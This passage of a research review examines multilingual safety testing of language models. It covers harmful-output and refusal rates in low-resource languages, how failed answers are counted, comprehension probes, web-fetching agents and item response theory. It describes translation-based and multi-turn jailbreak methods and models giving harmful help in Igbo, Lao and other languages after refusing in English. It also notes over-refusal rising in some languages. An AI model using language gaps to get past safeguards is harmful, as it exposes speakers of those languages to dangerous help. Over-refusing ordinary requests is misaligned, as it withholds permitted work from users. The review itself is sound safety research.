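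Across all the models, the language of the request clearly affected whether answers were harmful, harmless or unrelated. When Marx and Dunaiski merged the harmless and unrelated answers, the effect of language was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). Counting unrelated answers as non-harmful therefore hid some of the differences between languages. With so few requests, the test could also have missed a real difference in harmful answers.

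The newer models may well be safer, but Marx and Dunaiski's comparison with an older study doesn't show it. They take the low rates as a sign that developers have fixed much of the problem, and compare their Swahili results with the 83.49% rate that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT. That figure comes from tests that added a deliberate attack. For plain requests in Swahili, ChatGPT's rate was 7.94%.

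Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, measures lost refusals instead of harmful answers. He sent 14 harmful requests in each language to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with around two million speakers. His measure of the loss is

loss = 1 − (refusal rate in the language) / (refusal rate in English)

For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. Faruna reports 0.55, which is 90% minus 35%, and makes the same error for the other three languages.

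Two problems with the method matter more than the arithmetic. The English requests were direct, while those in the other languages were framed with a story or historical setting, so the framing may explain some of the lost refusals. Faruna's software also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I can't", so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. *LSR* does document four cases, each in a different Nigerian language, in which the model gave harmful help after refusing the English counterpart. The finding that the model refuses less often in these languages is believable and fits other work on Yoruba and Igbo, but the measured size of the gap is not reliable.

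### What to do with failed answers

Many of these disagreements come from how researchers count answers that are neither harmful nor refusals. Deng and colleagues divide harmful answers by all answers, so failed answers count as safe. Shen and colleagues exclude failed answers. Faruna counts nearly everything that is not a recognised refusal as a loss of safety. In the earlier example of language B, where 100 requests produced 20 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 70 failed ones, the three methods give 10%, 33% and 80%. In language A, where no answers failed, they all give 10%.

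For Kamba, a language of Kenya, Shen and colleagues report a harmful rate of 28% among relevant answers and a following rate of 65%, which includes refusals. Multiplying the two, as with the Hausa figure earlier, gives a harmful rate of about 18% among all answers (0.28 × 0.65). The same conversion lowers the average for the nine low-resource languages from 30% to 22%. It also changes some rankings. Kamba's harmful rate is slightly higher than Urdu's among relevant answers (28% against 27%) but lower among all answers (18% against 19%).

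Leaving out failed answers removes part of the effect of language ability. In the earlier formula, with *u* for understanding, *r* for refusal and *g* for usable answers, refusals make up *ur* of all answers and harmful answers make up *u*(1 − *r*)*g*. The harmful share of the two together is

(1 − *r*)*g* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*g*)

The *u* cancels, so this rate no longer depends on how many requests the model understood. It still depends on *g*, which is why language B's rate is 33%, not 50%.

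When researchers publish all three categories, readers can see how much the choice matters. In the table below, the "highest possible" rate is the share of all answers that would be harmful if every failed answer had been harmful.

| Model and language | Harmful, of all answers | Failed | Harmful, without failed answers | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Zulu | 53% | 30% | 76% | 83% |
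| GPT-4, Hmong | 29% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 2 Chat, high-resource | 2.2% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, low-resource | 1.7% | 33.1% | 2.5% | 34.8% |
| Vicuna, English | 57% | 5% | 60% | 62% |
| Vicuna, low-resource | 29% | 62% | 75% | 91% |

GPT-4's harmful-output rate is much lower in Hmong than in Zulu when all answers are counted, but higher when unclear answers are excluded. GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, compared with 17% of the Zulu requests, and often responded to Hmong by just identifying the language or translating the request into English. Excluding unclear answers also changes Vicuna from looking safer in low-resource languages than in English to looking less safe. Llama 2 Chat's small advantage in low-resource languages becomes an equally small disadvantage.

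The true strength of the safeguards is unknown because nobody knows what the model would have done with the failed requests if it had been more capable, but the first and last columns set limits on it. If the low-resource rate is above the highest possible rate in the high-resource languages, failed answers can't account for the difference. Deng and colleagues' results for GPT-4 meet this condition, since 10.2% of all answers in low-resource languages were harmful, while the highest possible rate in high-resource languages was 4.0%. The results for Llama 2 Chat can't show which group has the higher rate, because the possible range in low-resource languages, from 1.7% to 34.8%, contains the whole range for high-resource languages.

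So a higher harmful-output rate in a low-resource language is stronger evidence than a lower one. If the rate is higher even when failed answers count as safe, speakers of that language receive more harmful answers, provided that the judge labelled the answers correctly.

Atil and colleagues don't report how many answers their judge labeled "invalid". They report only the harmful answers and acknowledge this as a limitation. Their HarmBench rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with dividing by all 200 requests, so they seem to have kept invalid answers in the denominator. This matters most for Claude Sonnet 4 in Bengali, where nine invalid answers (4.5%) would be enough to leave open whether the model is really safer than in English. Nine would not be surprising, since 4.1% of GPT-4's Bengali answers were invalid in the older test by Deng and colleagues.

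### Errors in the translated requests

An answer can also fail because the request made no sense. Ning and colleagues inspected 500 items that a language model had translated into each of Bengali and Malay, and found errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. Automatic correction and human editing reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. Not every error changes the meaning, but if a request has lost its harmful meaning, a harmless answer doesn't show that the model is safe. A test that relies on raw machine translation may therefore partly measure translation quality.

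Translation quality doesn't always change the result much. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average harmful-output rate across the nine languages rose from 10.2% to 11.2% of all answers. That average includes languages such as Chinese and Italian, for which machine translation was already good, so it is weaker evidence about Javanese or Bengali.

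Marx and Dunaiski argue that poor translation explains the low rates they found in another test, which used long conversations designed to overcome a model's refusals. The models gave harmful answers less often in Xhosa (46%) and Zulu (49%) than in English (73%), and gave more unrelated or garbled ones. When native speakers corrected the opening request and conducted the conversations themselves, the rates in Xhosa and Zulu rose by about 12 points. But the English rate rose by 15 points when people conducted the conversations, even though the English requests needed no translation. Much of the increase in Xhosa and Zulu may therefore have come from people adapting to the model's replies. The garbled answers do support the view that the low rates in those languages did not reflect stronger refusals.

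Even a perfectly translated test still covers the dangers chosen for the English version. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) against treating multilingual testing as translation alone, because a test should also fit the culture, institutions and threats of the place where people use the model.

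### What developers publish

Developers could settle some of these questions for their own models, but they publish few figures by language. They usually report safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on single harmful requests, tested only in English. Anthropic describes the testing as a shortened evaluation for a minor update.

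Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to its system card. The rate differed minimally between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. This is evidence that refusals can carry over between languages with different scripts and grammars. But all seven languages are high- or medium-resource by the measure Deng and colleagues use, which is a language's share of Common Crawl. The result doesn't extend to Bengali or Swahili, where the older tests found the largest gaps.

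Results labelled "multilingual performance" do not always measure safety. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) covers models that classify content as safe or unsafe, but its multilingual results come from a general knowledge exam in 14 languages. They do not show whether the models recognise harmful requests in those languages.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, responds harmlessly to a high proportion of single harmful requests. It also reports that the model handles these requests better on Anthropic's website, where it receives additional safety instructions, than through the API without them. Outside researchers usually test models through the API, so their rates may differ from what website users experience. The independent comparisons described here include neither Opus 5 nor Mythos Preview, so they provide no harmful-output rate for either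 model in any low-resource language.

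## What the non-harmful answers contain: refusals, deflections and failures

Sorting the non-harmful answers by type gives more direct evidence of why a harmful-output rate is low. Nawal and colleagues did this for the ten models they tested, and separately checked which requests the models had understood. The small open models gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages than in English, but they gave more failed answers and did not refuse more often. The commercial models gave more harmful answers in those languages and refused less often.

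### How the test worked

Each of the 296 harmful requests came with the address of a web page that contained the requested help. A model could decline to fetch the page. If it fetched the page, it received the text and wrote an answer, which could still be a refusal. In the main experiment, the researchers translated only the request and left the page and the model's instructions in English.

Four of the ten models are small open ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the settings a model learns in training. Two are larger open models, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. The other four, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, are closed, meaning their developers don't release the parameters. These four date from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable models.

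After GPT-4o labelled the answers, a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the non-harmful ones alongside the request and the page. It sorted them into refusals, language deflections, failed answers (including those too general to use) and harm-like answers, which contain some harmful help despite being labelled non-harmful.

For the comprehension probe, the researchers showed each model the translated request without the web page. They told it not to carry out or refuse the request, but to summarise it in one English sentence and say whether it was harmful. GPT-4o then compared the summary with the original English request and counted the request as understood if both described the same goal.

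### Fewer harmful answers from small models, but no more refusals

The table shows how the four small models answered after fetching the page, as percentages of the answers the judge could score. The lower-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each model counts equally in the averages.

| Type of answer | English | Lower-resource languages | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
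| Harmful | 64.3 | 52.7 | −11.6 |
| Refusal | 25.7 | 24.1 | −1.6 |
| Failed | 8.2 | 22.0 | +13.8 |
| Harm-like | 1.8 | 1.1 | −0.7 |

The rate of harmful answers (first row) was almost 12 points lower in the lower-resource languages. Refusals also fell slightly, while failed answers rose by more than harmful answers fell. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* had suggested that limited ability explained low harmful-output rates in Swahili, and these counts support that explanation for other small models.

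Excluding failed answers brings the two rates much closer, to 70.0% in English (64.3/91.8) and 67.6% in the lower-resource languages (52.7/78.0). If every failed answer had been harmful, the rates would have been 72.5% and 74.7%. The possible range for the lower-resource languages (52.7% to 74.7%) contains the whole English range (64.3% to 72.5%), so the lower rate doesn't show that these models have stronger safeguards in the lower-resource languages.

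The refusal rate looks stable partly because the average gives each model equal weight. If all the scored answers in the published counts are pooled instead, refusals fall from about 22% in English to 15% in the lower-resource languages, and failed answers rise from about 8% to 28%. The two methods probably give different results because of Llama-3.2-3B, which had by far the lowest harmful-output rate of the four models but produced only 12% of the pooled lower-resource answers. With either method, refusals don't account for the drop in harmful output.

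The two Llama models have few scored answers because they often fetched a page but returned no final text, and the researchers excluded those cases. Llama-3.1-8B fetched the page for all 296 Lao requests, but only 69 of its answers were scored. Across the four small models, about 65% of fetches in English and 61% in the lower-resource languages led to a scored answer. Missing answers are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between languages, but the Llama results come from a minority of those models' fetches.

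The audit also has no separate figure for language deflection in this experiment. If a model declined because it couldn't read Lao, its answer must have been counted under another label, perhaps as a refusal. No person checked the audit's labels. When the researchers repeated the audit without telling GPT-5.4-mini which model had written each answer, 94.6% of the labels stayed the same, but GPT-5.4-mini could have made the same mistakes both times.

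The size of the drop in harm is also uncertain. The researchers machine-translated samples of Igbo and Swahili answers from all ten models into English and had GPT-4o judge them again. The share labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1% for Igbo and from 51.4% to 58.8% for Swahili, so GPT-4o may have missed some harm in the original languages. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a judge from another company, labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did in all four lower-resource languages, which suggests that GPT-4o overcounted harm.

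Bad translations of the requests explain little of the drop. The small models' harmful-output rate was 12.8 points lower in Igbo than in English on the full set of requests, and 10.5 points lower on the 202 Igbo requests that three automated judges accepted as faithful translations.

### Which requests the models understood

In the comprehension probe, the small models understood nearly every English request but only one in ten Igbo requests. The table shows the percentage of requests understood among those for which the models returned a readable summary.

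| Models | English | Chinese | Hindi | Haitian Creole | Swahili | Lao | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 99.2 | 93.6 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| Larger open | 99.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 78.2 | 92.9 | 60.1 |
| Closed | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 | 94.7 | 73.5 |

Faulty translations are not the main reason for the low scores. Among the Igbo requests that passed the most translation checks, the small models still understood only 14.2%.

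A model can also understand a request without recognising it as harmful. When the small models understood an English request, they labelled it harmful only 67.0% of the time. In the four lower-resource languages, the share ranged from 57.9% in Swahili to 71.7% in Igbo. The models therefore recognised harm in the requests they understood about as often in these languages as in English, although the requests they understood may have been the more obvious ones.

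The small models' harmful-output rates were 71.0% on understood requests and 53.7% on misunderstood ones. Nawal and colleagues also report the models' rates for the same requests in English, which make these figures easier to interpret. The table gives the English rate first, then the rate in the four lower-resource languages, both as percentages of scored answers.

| Requests included | Understood in the probe | Not understood |
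|---|---|---|
| Without copyright requests | 67.9 → 71.0 | 63.8 → 53.7 |
| All requests | 79.8 → 69.4 | 71.9 → 55.8 |

Without the copyright requests, the harmful-output rate stayed about the same on requests the models understood and fell by 10 points on those they did not. Chinese and Hindi show the same pattern. The rate went from 64.4% in English to 64.1% on understood requests, and from 64.4% to 52.5% on the others. We would expect this pattern if misunderstanding, rather than better refusals, lowered the rate.

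The result is less clear when the copyright requests are included, because harmful answers then become less common for understood requests too. The researchers separate these requests because a "harmful" answer to one only means that the model reproduced text from the page. That is a good reason, but the finding that harm stayed level on understood requests depends on this separation.

The simple formula, *H* = *u*(1 − *r*)*g*, fails here because the small models often gave harmful answers to requests they had misunderstood. They understood an average of 32.0% of requests in the lower-resource languages, so under the formula their harmful-output rate could not exceed 32%, but the observed rate was 52.7%.

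The small models could repeat parts of the English page, and they mostly answered in English. Language-detection software classed between 69% and 89% of their answers to prompts in the four languages as English, though the figures for Igbo and Haitian Creole are upper limits because the software doesn't recognise those languages. A model that can search the web may therefore lose much of the accidental protection that poor language skills give an ordinary chatbot.

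### More harmful answers from closed models

The closed models moved in the opposite direction. After they fetched a page, 46.5% of their scored answers were harmful in English and 60.7% in the lower-resource languages. Refusals fell from 47.9% to 32.4%, while failed answers rose only from 3.2% to 5.1%. The 14.2-point rise in harm is close to the 15.5-point fall in refusals.

Failed answers can't explain this difference. Even if every failed English answer had been harmful, the English rate would be 49.7%, well below 60.7%. But the closed models gave harmful answers even more often in Chinese and Hindi, at an average of 67.2%, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages.

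The closed models gave fewer non-harmful answers outside English, but most of those answers were still refusals rather than deflections or failures. Refusals made up between 65.6% (Igbo) and 88.2% (Lao) of non-harmful answers, compared with 90.9% in English.

The closed models were no less likely to produce harmful output when they misunderstood a request. Excluding the copyright requests, their harmful-output rate on requests they understood was 67.1% in the lower-resource languages and 47.8% in English. On requests they misunderstood, it was 70.7%, compared with 42.7% for the same requests in English. This may be because a model that misunderstands a request fails to identify it as harmful but can still summarise an English page competently.

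The two larger open models understood similar shares of the requests, but their non-harmful answers differed widely. Across all seven languages, refusals made up 86.9% of Qwen-3.5-27B's non-harmful answers but only 30.3% of Gemma-4-31B's. Another 43.4% of Gemma's were failures, and the remaining 26.3% were harm-like, meaning that the second automated check found harmful help in them.

### Fetching the page

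All these harmful-output rates leave out requests for which the model never fetched the page. On average, the ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. The small models did so for 61.7% in English and 92.1% in the four lower-resource languages. The first safety decision, whether to fetch the page, was therefore weaker in the same languages where the small models' answers looked less harmful.

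For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the choice of denominator reverses the comparison between English and Lao. The model fetched the page for 117 of the 296 English requests, and 73.5% of those answers were harmful. In Lao, it fetched the page for all 296 requests, and 48.5% of the scored answers were harmful. Lao has the lower rate by this measure, but it produced more harmful answers overall, about 143 (48% of all requests sent) compared with about 86 (29%) in English. The 73.5% rate covers only the English requests that the model had begun to carry out.

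These totals leave out harmful answers that a model gave without fetching the page. Such answers made up 2.0% of all responses without a fetch, but 24.5% of those from Gemma-4-31B in Igbo.

For the small models, harmful answers after a fetch rose from 32.3% of all requests in English to between 45.4% and 50.5% in the lower-resource languages. These percentages exclude requests whose answers couldn't be scored. In a comparison limited to the same requests and models, the increases were much smaller, from 0.6 percentage points in Lao to 8.6 in Swahili, and only the Swahili and Haitian Creole increases were statistically clear. The small models may therefore be somewhat less safe in these two languages once fetching is included, even though a smaller share of their answers was harmful.

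To check whether the models had simply become more eager to use the tool in unfamiliar languages, the researchers kept the same pages but replaced each harmful request with a harmless one for a summary. The closed models fetched the page for about 95% of these harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, they fetched it 39.1% of the time in English and 73.3% in Igbo, so the gap between harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 points in English to 22.0 in Igbo. For the small models, the gap fell from 35.5 points to 1.4, and they fetched the page for almost every request in Igbo, harmful or not.

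Machine-translating the requests back into English before showing them to the closed models removed most of the increase. The models then fetched the page for 50.0% of the harmful Igbo requests. Some increase remained, perhaps because two rounds of translation had made the requests sound less dangerous. The increase also occurred when the user gave no address and the closed models had to find a page themselves. They tried to fetch one for 14.9% of the harmful requests in English and 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages.

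A response in which the model doesn't fetch a page isn't always a refusal either. In Haitian Creole, the small models gave 74 such responses, of which 54.1% were refusals and 36.5% were failed answers. All 192 such responses from the closed models were refusals, after the researchers excluded empty answers from Claude Sonnet 4.

### English requests with answers in another language

Another experiment tested reading and writing separately from understanding the request. The researchers kept the request in English but translated the page into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili and told the model to answer in that language. For two of these languages, the table shows the percentage of non-harmful answers with each type of content.

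| Models and language | Refusal | Language deflection | Failed | Harm-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open, Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Small open, Igbo | 8.9 | 19.3 | 69.6 | 2.2 |
| Closed, Chinese | 76.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Closed, Igbo | 81.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The small models understood almost every request in the probe when it was in English, so the difficulty of the requests can't explain the failed answers in Igbo. Those failures must mostly come from trouble reading or writing Igbo. Fewer than one in ten of the non-harmful Igbo answers were refusals.

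Some answers counted as failures may have been deliberate, because a model can avoid giving dangerous help by staying vague. In Igbo and Swahili together, language deflections and failures made up 79.2% of the small models' non-harmful answers. Leaving vague answers out of the failures lowers this to 62.5%, still far above the 17.9% that were refusals. In Chinese and Hindi, the same change lowers the share from 51.5% to 34.5%, below the 40.0% that were refusals. The main reason for non-harmful answers in these two languages therefore depends on whether vague answers count as failures.

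On requests that the four small models pursued under both instructions, the share of harmful answers fell from 78.6% when they had to answer in English to 65.4% in Igbo or Swahili. Without Qwen-2.5-3B, the weakest writer of the four, the share rose by 1.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. Having to write in a low-resource language therefore greatly reduced harmful answers from Qwen-2.5-3B, but not from the other three models as a group.

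On Swahili prompts, GPT-4.1's harmful-output rate was 21.7 points lower when it had to answer in Swahili rather than English. Across the four closed models, refusals rose from 30.6% of answers under the English instruction to 48.3% under the Swahili instruction. This increase is closer to robustness from alignment, because the models declined more often on grounds of harm. But their combined harmful-output rate fell by only 3.8 points, so most of the additional refusals replaced other kinds of non-harmful answer.

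### Other studies that classify non-harmful answers

*TukaBench* also separates refusals from off-target and incoherent answers, which it calls "deflected". These correspond to failed answers in this report, not to language deflection. The models tested had no web page to copy from, so the results are closer to ordinary chatbot use.

On average, the sixteen models gave harmful answers to 15.8% of requests in English and 17.2% in six African languages. Refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, while failed answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. For every 100 requests, there were about 15 fewer refusals and 14 more failed answers, so most of the drop in refusals does not show up in the harmful-output rate.

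Six of the sixteen models had a lower harmful-output rate in the African languages than in English. For GPT-3.5 and Grok-3, the difference was less than two percentage points. The other four show that a lower rate can have different causes. The figures are percentages of all harmful requests, with English first.

| Model | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.1 → 15.6 | 64.8 → 75.5 | 9.1 → 8.9 |
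| Grok-4 | 23.1 → 9.0 | 72.1 → 78.7 | 4.8 → 12.3 |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9 → 11.6 | 78.7 → 78.1 | 3.4 → 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 |

Gemma-3-27B refused more often in the African languages than in English, which accounts for its whole drop in harmful answers. It may have detected harmful requests better or simply refused more requests of every kind. For Grok-4, refusals account for a little under half of the drop. Grok-4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused about as often as in English, and failed answers replaced some of the harmful ones.

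That doesn't mean Opus 4.8 is less safe in these languages. If failed answers are excluded, its harmful-output rate is 8.6% in the African languages and 11.9% in English. But if all the failed answers had been harmful, the rate in the African languages would have been 20.1%, so we can't tell from these results whether the model is safer in the African languages or in English.

Claude Haiku 4.5 became less safe in low-resource languages in both studies. In *TukaBench*, its harmful-output rate rose from 13.9% in English to 32.6% in the African languages, while refusals fell from 81.0% to 43.4%. It therefore refuses less often even without a harmful web page to summarise. The contrast with the newer Opus 4.8 suggests that the results for closed models in 2025 may not apply to their successors.

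Gemini 3.1 Pro handles English well, yet 21.9% of its English answers were labelled "deflected", and only 2.1% were harmful. Some of the deflected answers were probably deliberate attempts to avoid the harmful part of a request, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to understand. In the African languages, 44.0% of its answers were deflected, and the labels don't show how much of the increase came from poor comprehension.

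A model has less reason to avoid harmless requests, so poor answers to them are better evidence of trouble with the language. On the harmless requests in *TukaBench*, Opus 4.8 gave off-target or incoherent answers to 16% in English and an average of 28% in the six African languages. The gap points to difficulty with those languages, although the requests resembled harmful ones and the model may have evaded some of them.

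Native speakers also sorted 250 answers from five models in each of the six African languages. They classed 51.2% in Igbo and 63.2% in Amharic as off-target, compared with 9.2% in Swahili, so automated judging alone does not explain the high rates of failed answers in some low-resource languages. But the automated judge, already unreliable in Amharic, agreed with the speakers on only 57.8% of the Igbo answers, compared with 79.8% in Swahili. Nawal and colleagues used a different automated judge for their audit, but without a similar check, their Igbo figures may contain many errors.

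*SpeechJBB* (2026) used the same kind of classification for nine models that take spoken requests. When speakers mixed two languages in one request, the models carried out 55.7% of harmless requests, compared with 70.9% in a single language. Off-target answers to harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Harmful answers also rose, from 16.4% to 20.9% of harmful requests, although lower comprehension alone should have made them rarer. The test covers mixed speech, not low-resource languages specifically, but it again shows models losing refusals faster than they lose the ability to help.

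*Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries* (2023) separated language deflections from other answers, labelling an answer "no support" when ChatGPT declined because it didn't support a language. When the researchers specified the language in which ChatGPT should reply, the number of "no support" answers more than tripled, and the number labelled as successful breaches of its safeguards fell by half. In that part of the study, the labellers disagreed most often about the "no support" answers.

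## Measurements that try to remove the effect of language ability

Sorting non-harmful answers by type means reading every answer and guessing why it turned out harmless. Researchers have tried three other ways to keep language ability out of the comparison. One uses a statistical model to split each result into several causes. Another counts only the requests that the language model answered safely in English, and a third has the language model choose between ready-made answers instead of writing its own. All three still depend on whether the language model can read the request.

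### Item response theory

School examiners face a similar problem. A pupil's mark depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions, so 60% on a hard paper may show more ability than 70% on an easy one. Item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together from a record of which pupils answered which questions correctly.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, apply the method to safety. Language models take the place of pupils, harmful requests take the place of questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. They sent the 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at several levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. They sent each configuration every request ten times in every language, for about 1.9 million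 answers (61 × 3,150 × 10). GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or less counted as unsafe. They dropped the 0.7% of answers that were invalid.

Their formula for the chance of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket describes the model, where θ is its general safety and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in this language. The second describes the request, where β is its difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any further difficulty specific to this request in this language. α is how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

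For a model with θ = 2 and a request with β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. In a low-resource language with γ = 0.5, where the model has δ = −0.5, the chance is σ(1.5 − 0.5), or 73%. If the request is also unusually hard in that language (τ = 1), the chance falls to σ(0), or 50%.

A single model's results can't separate δ from γ, since δ = −1 with γ = 0 would give the same 73%. Separating them requires running the same test on many models. A loss of safety in a language is then assigned to γ if all the models show it and to δ if only one does.

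### Models that were least safe in English

When Deng and colleagues sent these requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, English had the fewest harmful answers. In the newer test, English had the most overall and was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. But the GPT models still tended to do worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The 22 configurations come from only a few models: all 16 Grok configurations (four models), all four settings of one DeepSeek model, and two of the five Claude configurations. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. The reversal also depends on the requests. With another test set, XSafety, it again appeared in 22 of 53 configurations, but eight Grok configurations no longer showed it and eight GPT configurations now did.

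The reversal was largest for Grok, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, excluding invalid answers. The Grok versions that don't reason before answering had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

To check whether Grok had failed to understand the low-resource languages, the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model to flag answers that showed signs of incomprehension. It flagged 2.2% of answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese combined, and 4.0% in Javanese alone. Even if all the flagged Javanese answers had been harmful, the harmful-output rate in Javanese would have risen only from 15.4% to about 19.5%, still below the English rate of 22.0%. Obvious language failures therefore don't explain Grok's lower rates.

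Subtler misunderstandings might explain part of the difference. This check counted an answer as genuine if the model engaged with the content at all, so a fluent answer to a slightly different question could pass. A comprehension probe would have caught more of these cases. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that did worst in English and found detailed help in English but short refusals in low-resource languages, which supports their view that the refusals were real.

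In low-resource languages, ten attempts at the same request also more often produced a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. A test with one attempt per request can't show this inconsistency. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful in each of two languages. If the same 10% of requests always get harmful answers in the first language, only those requests will have produced a harmful answer after ten attempts. If every request in the second language has an independent 10% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, about 65% of requests will have produced at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

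### What the language term measures

Zhang and colleagues calculate γ, which they call the "global processing difficulty" of a language, only from whether answers were safe. It therefore doesn't measure comprehension directly, though its name suggests that it does. γ rises if models understand Swahili perfectly but have never learned to refuse in it, or if they understand just enough to help but not enough to notice the danger. If they misunderstand requests completely and return harmless nonsense that the judge counts as safe, γ falls, and the language looks easier than it is.

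Languages A and B from the earlier example had the same harmful-output rate, so if failed answers count as safe, the formula provides no basis for giving them different values of γ. Dropping the failed answers, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes B look less safe, but it still doesn't measure how many requests the model understood.

Dropping 0.7% of answers hardly affects the results for these commercial models. It would matter much more for small open models, which give many more failed answers in lower-resource languages. To separate incomprehension from weak refusal, the formula would need a second measurement for each request, such as a comprehension probe, alongside the safety result. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* has data closer to this, with human labels for comprehension, harmfulness and helpfulness.

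The formula predicts results well. On a random fifth of the results, held back for testing, its AUC was 0.940. AUC is the chance that the formula rates a randomly chosen safe answer as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When an entire language was held out, the formula's AUC was 0.875, while the best of the simpler methods in that comparison, each model's average safety rate, scored 0.701. The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, each request's average safety rate in the other languages. When a whole family of models was held out, a table of average safety rates for each request and language did better than the formula, scoring 0.863 to the formula's 0.834.

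Good predictions don't settle what γ means, because they would be the same whether it stood for poor comprehension or missing safety training.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each question right, regardless of group. A math question about cricket scores fails this condition if one group has never seen cricket. A translated safety test fails it if two equally safe models, one tested in English and one in Thai, get different results on the same request.

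The τ term is meant to account for such requests. But if every request is one point harder in Swahili, raising γ by one gives the same predictions as raising every τ by one. Examiners deal with this by choosing anchor items, which are questions they assume work the same way in both groups, and measuring the other questions against them.

Zhang and colleagues removed requests that nearly all models answered safely or nearly all answered unsafely, then used a standard procedure to look for anchors among the rest. They found no request that behaved the same way in all ten languages, so they used the 40 that varied least. Relative to these, 44% of the other requests were harder in Javanese than expected from the language's overall difficulty, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the remaining languages.

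They also tested their method for choosing anchors on simulated data where they knew which requests were faulty. When half of the requests were faulty, some too hard and some too easy, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When the faulty requests were all too hard or all too easy, 60% of the anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture based on the real results, 27% were faulty. Poor comprehension could easily shift many requests in the same direction, which is the case where the method works worst.

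Safety may also not be a single trait. In the MultiJail results, models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others, so Zhang and colleagues use a single θ. The evidence for a single trait was much weaker on XSafety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety tests across 192 models and needed three traits: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

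Strictness can inflate θ on a test made up of harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a very high θ. Refusing requests that look harmless also raises θ, and GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail requests as mostly or entirely harmless in appearance. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English and 80.6% in Bengali. Another model refused unsafe requests about as often in every language, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A score based only on harmful requests would reflect Llama's drop in refusals but not the other model's rise in over-refusal.

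### How much translation errors matter

A request that loses its harmful meaning in translation can make a model look safer than it is, or less safe if a judge counts a helpful answer to the now harmless question as a safety failure. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) found the second error in Latvian, where 2 of the 19 "harmful" requests that models accepted had become harmless in translation.

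Even MultiJail, which native speakers translated, has translation errors. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 of its translations. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, about 11% in all. In Bengali, a request about starting a car without its key became one about warming the car up. Models answered the Bengali version safely only 43% of the time, and it had one of the highest values of τ in the study.

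Poor translations had a mean τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones, but they are too rare to explain most of the differences between languages. Translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ.

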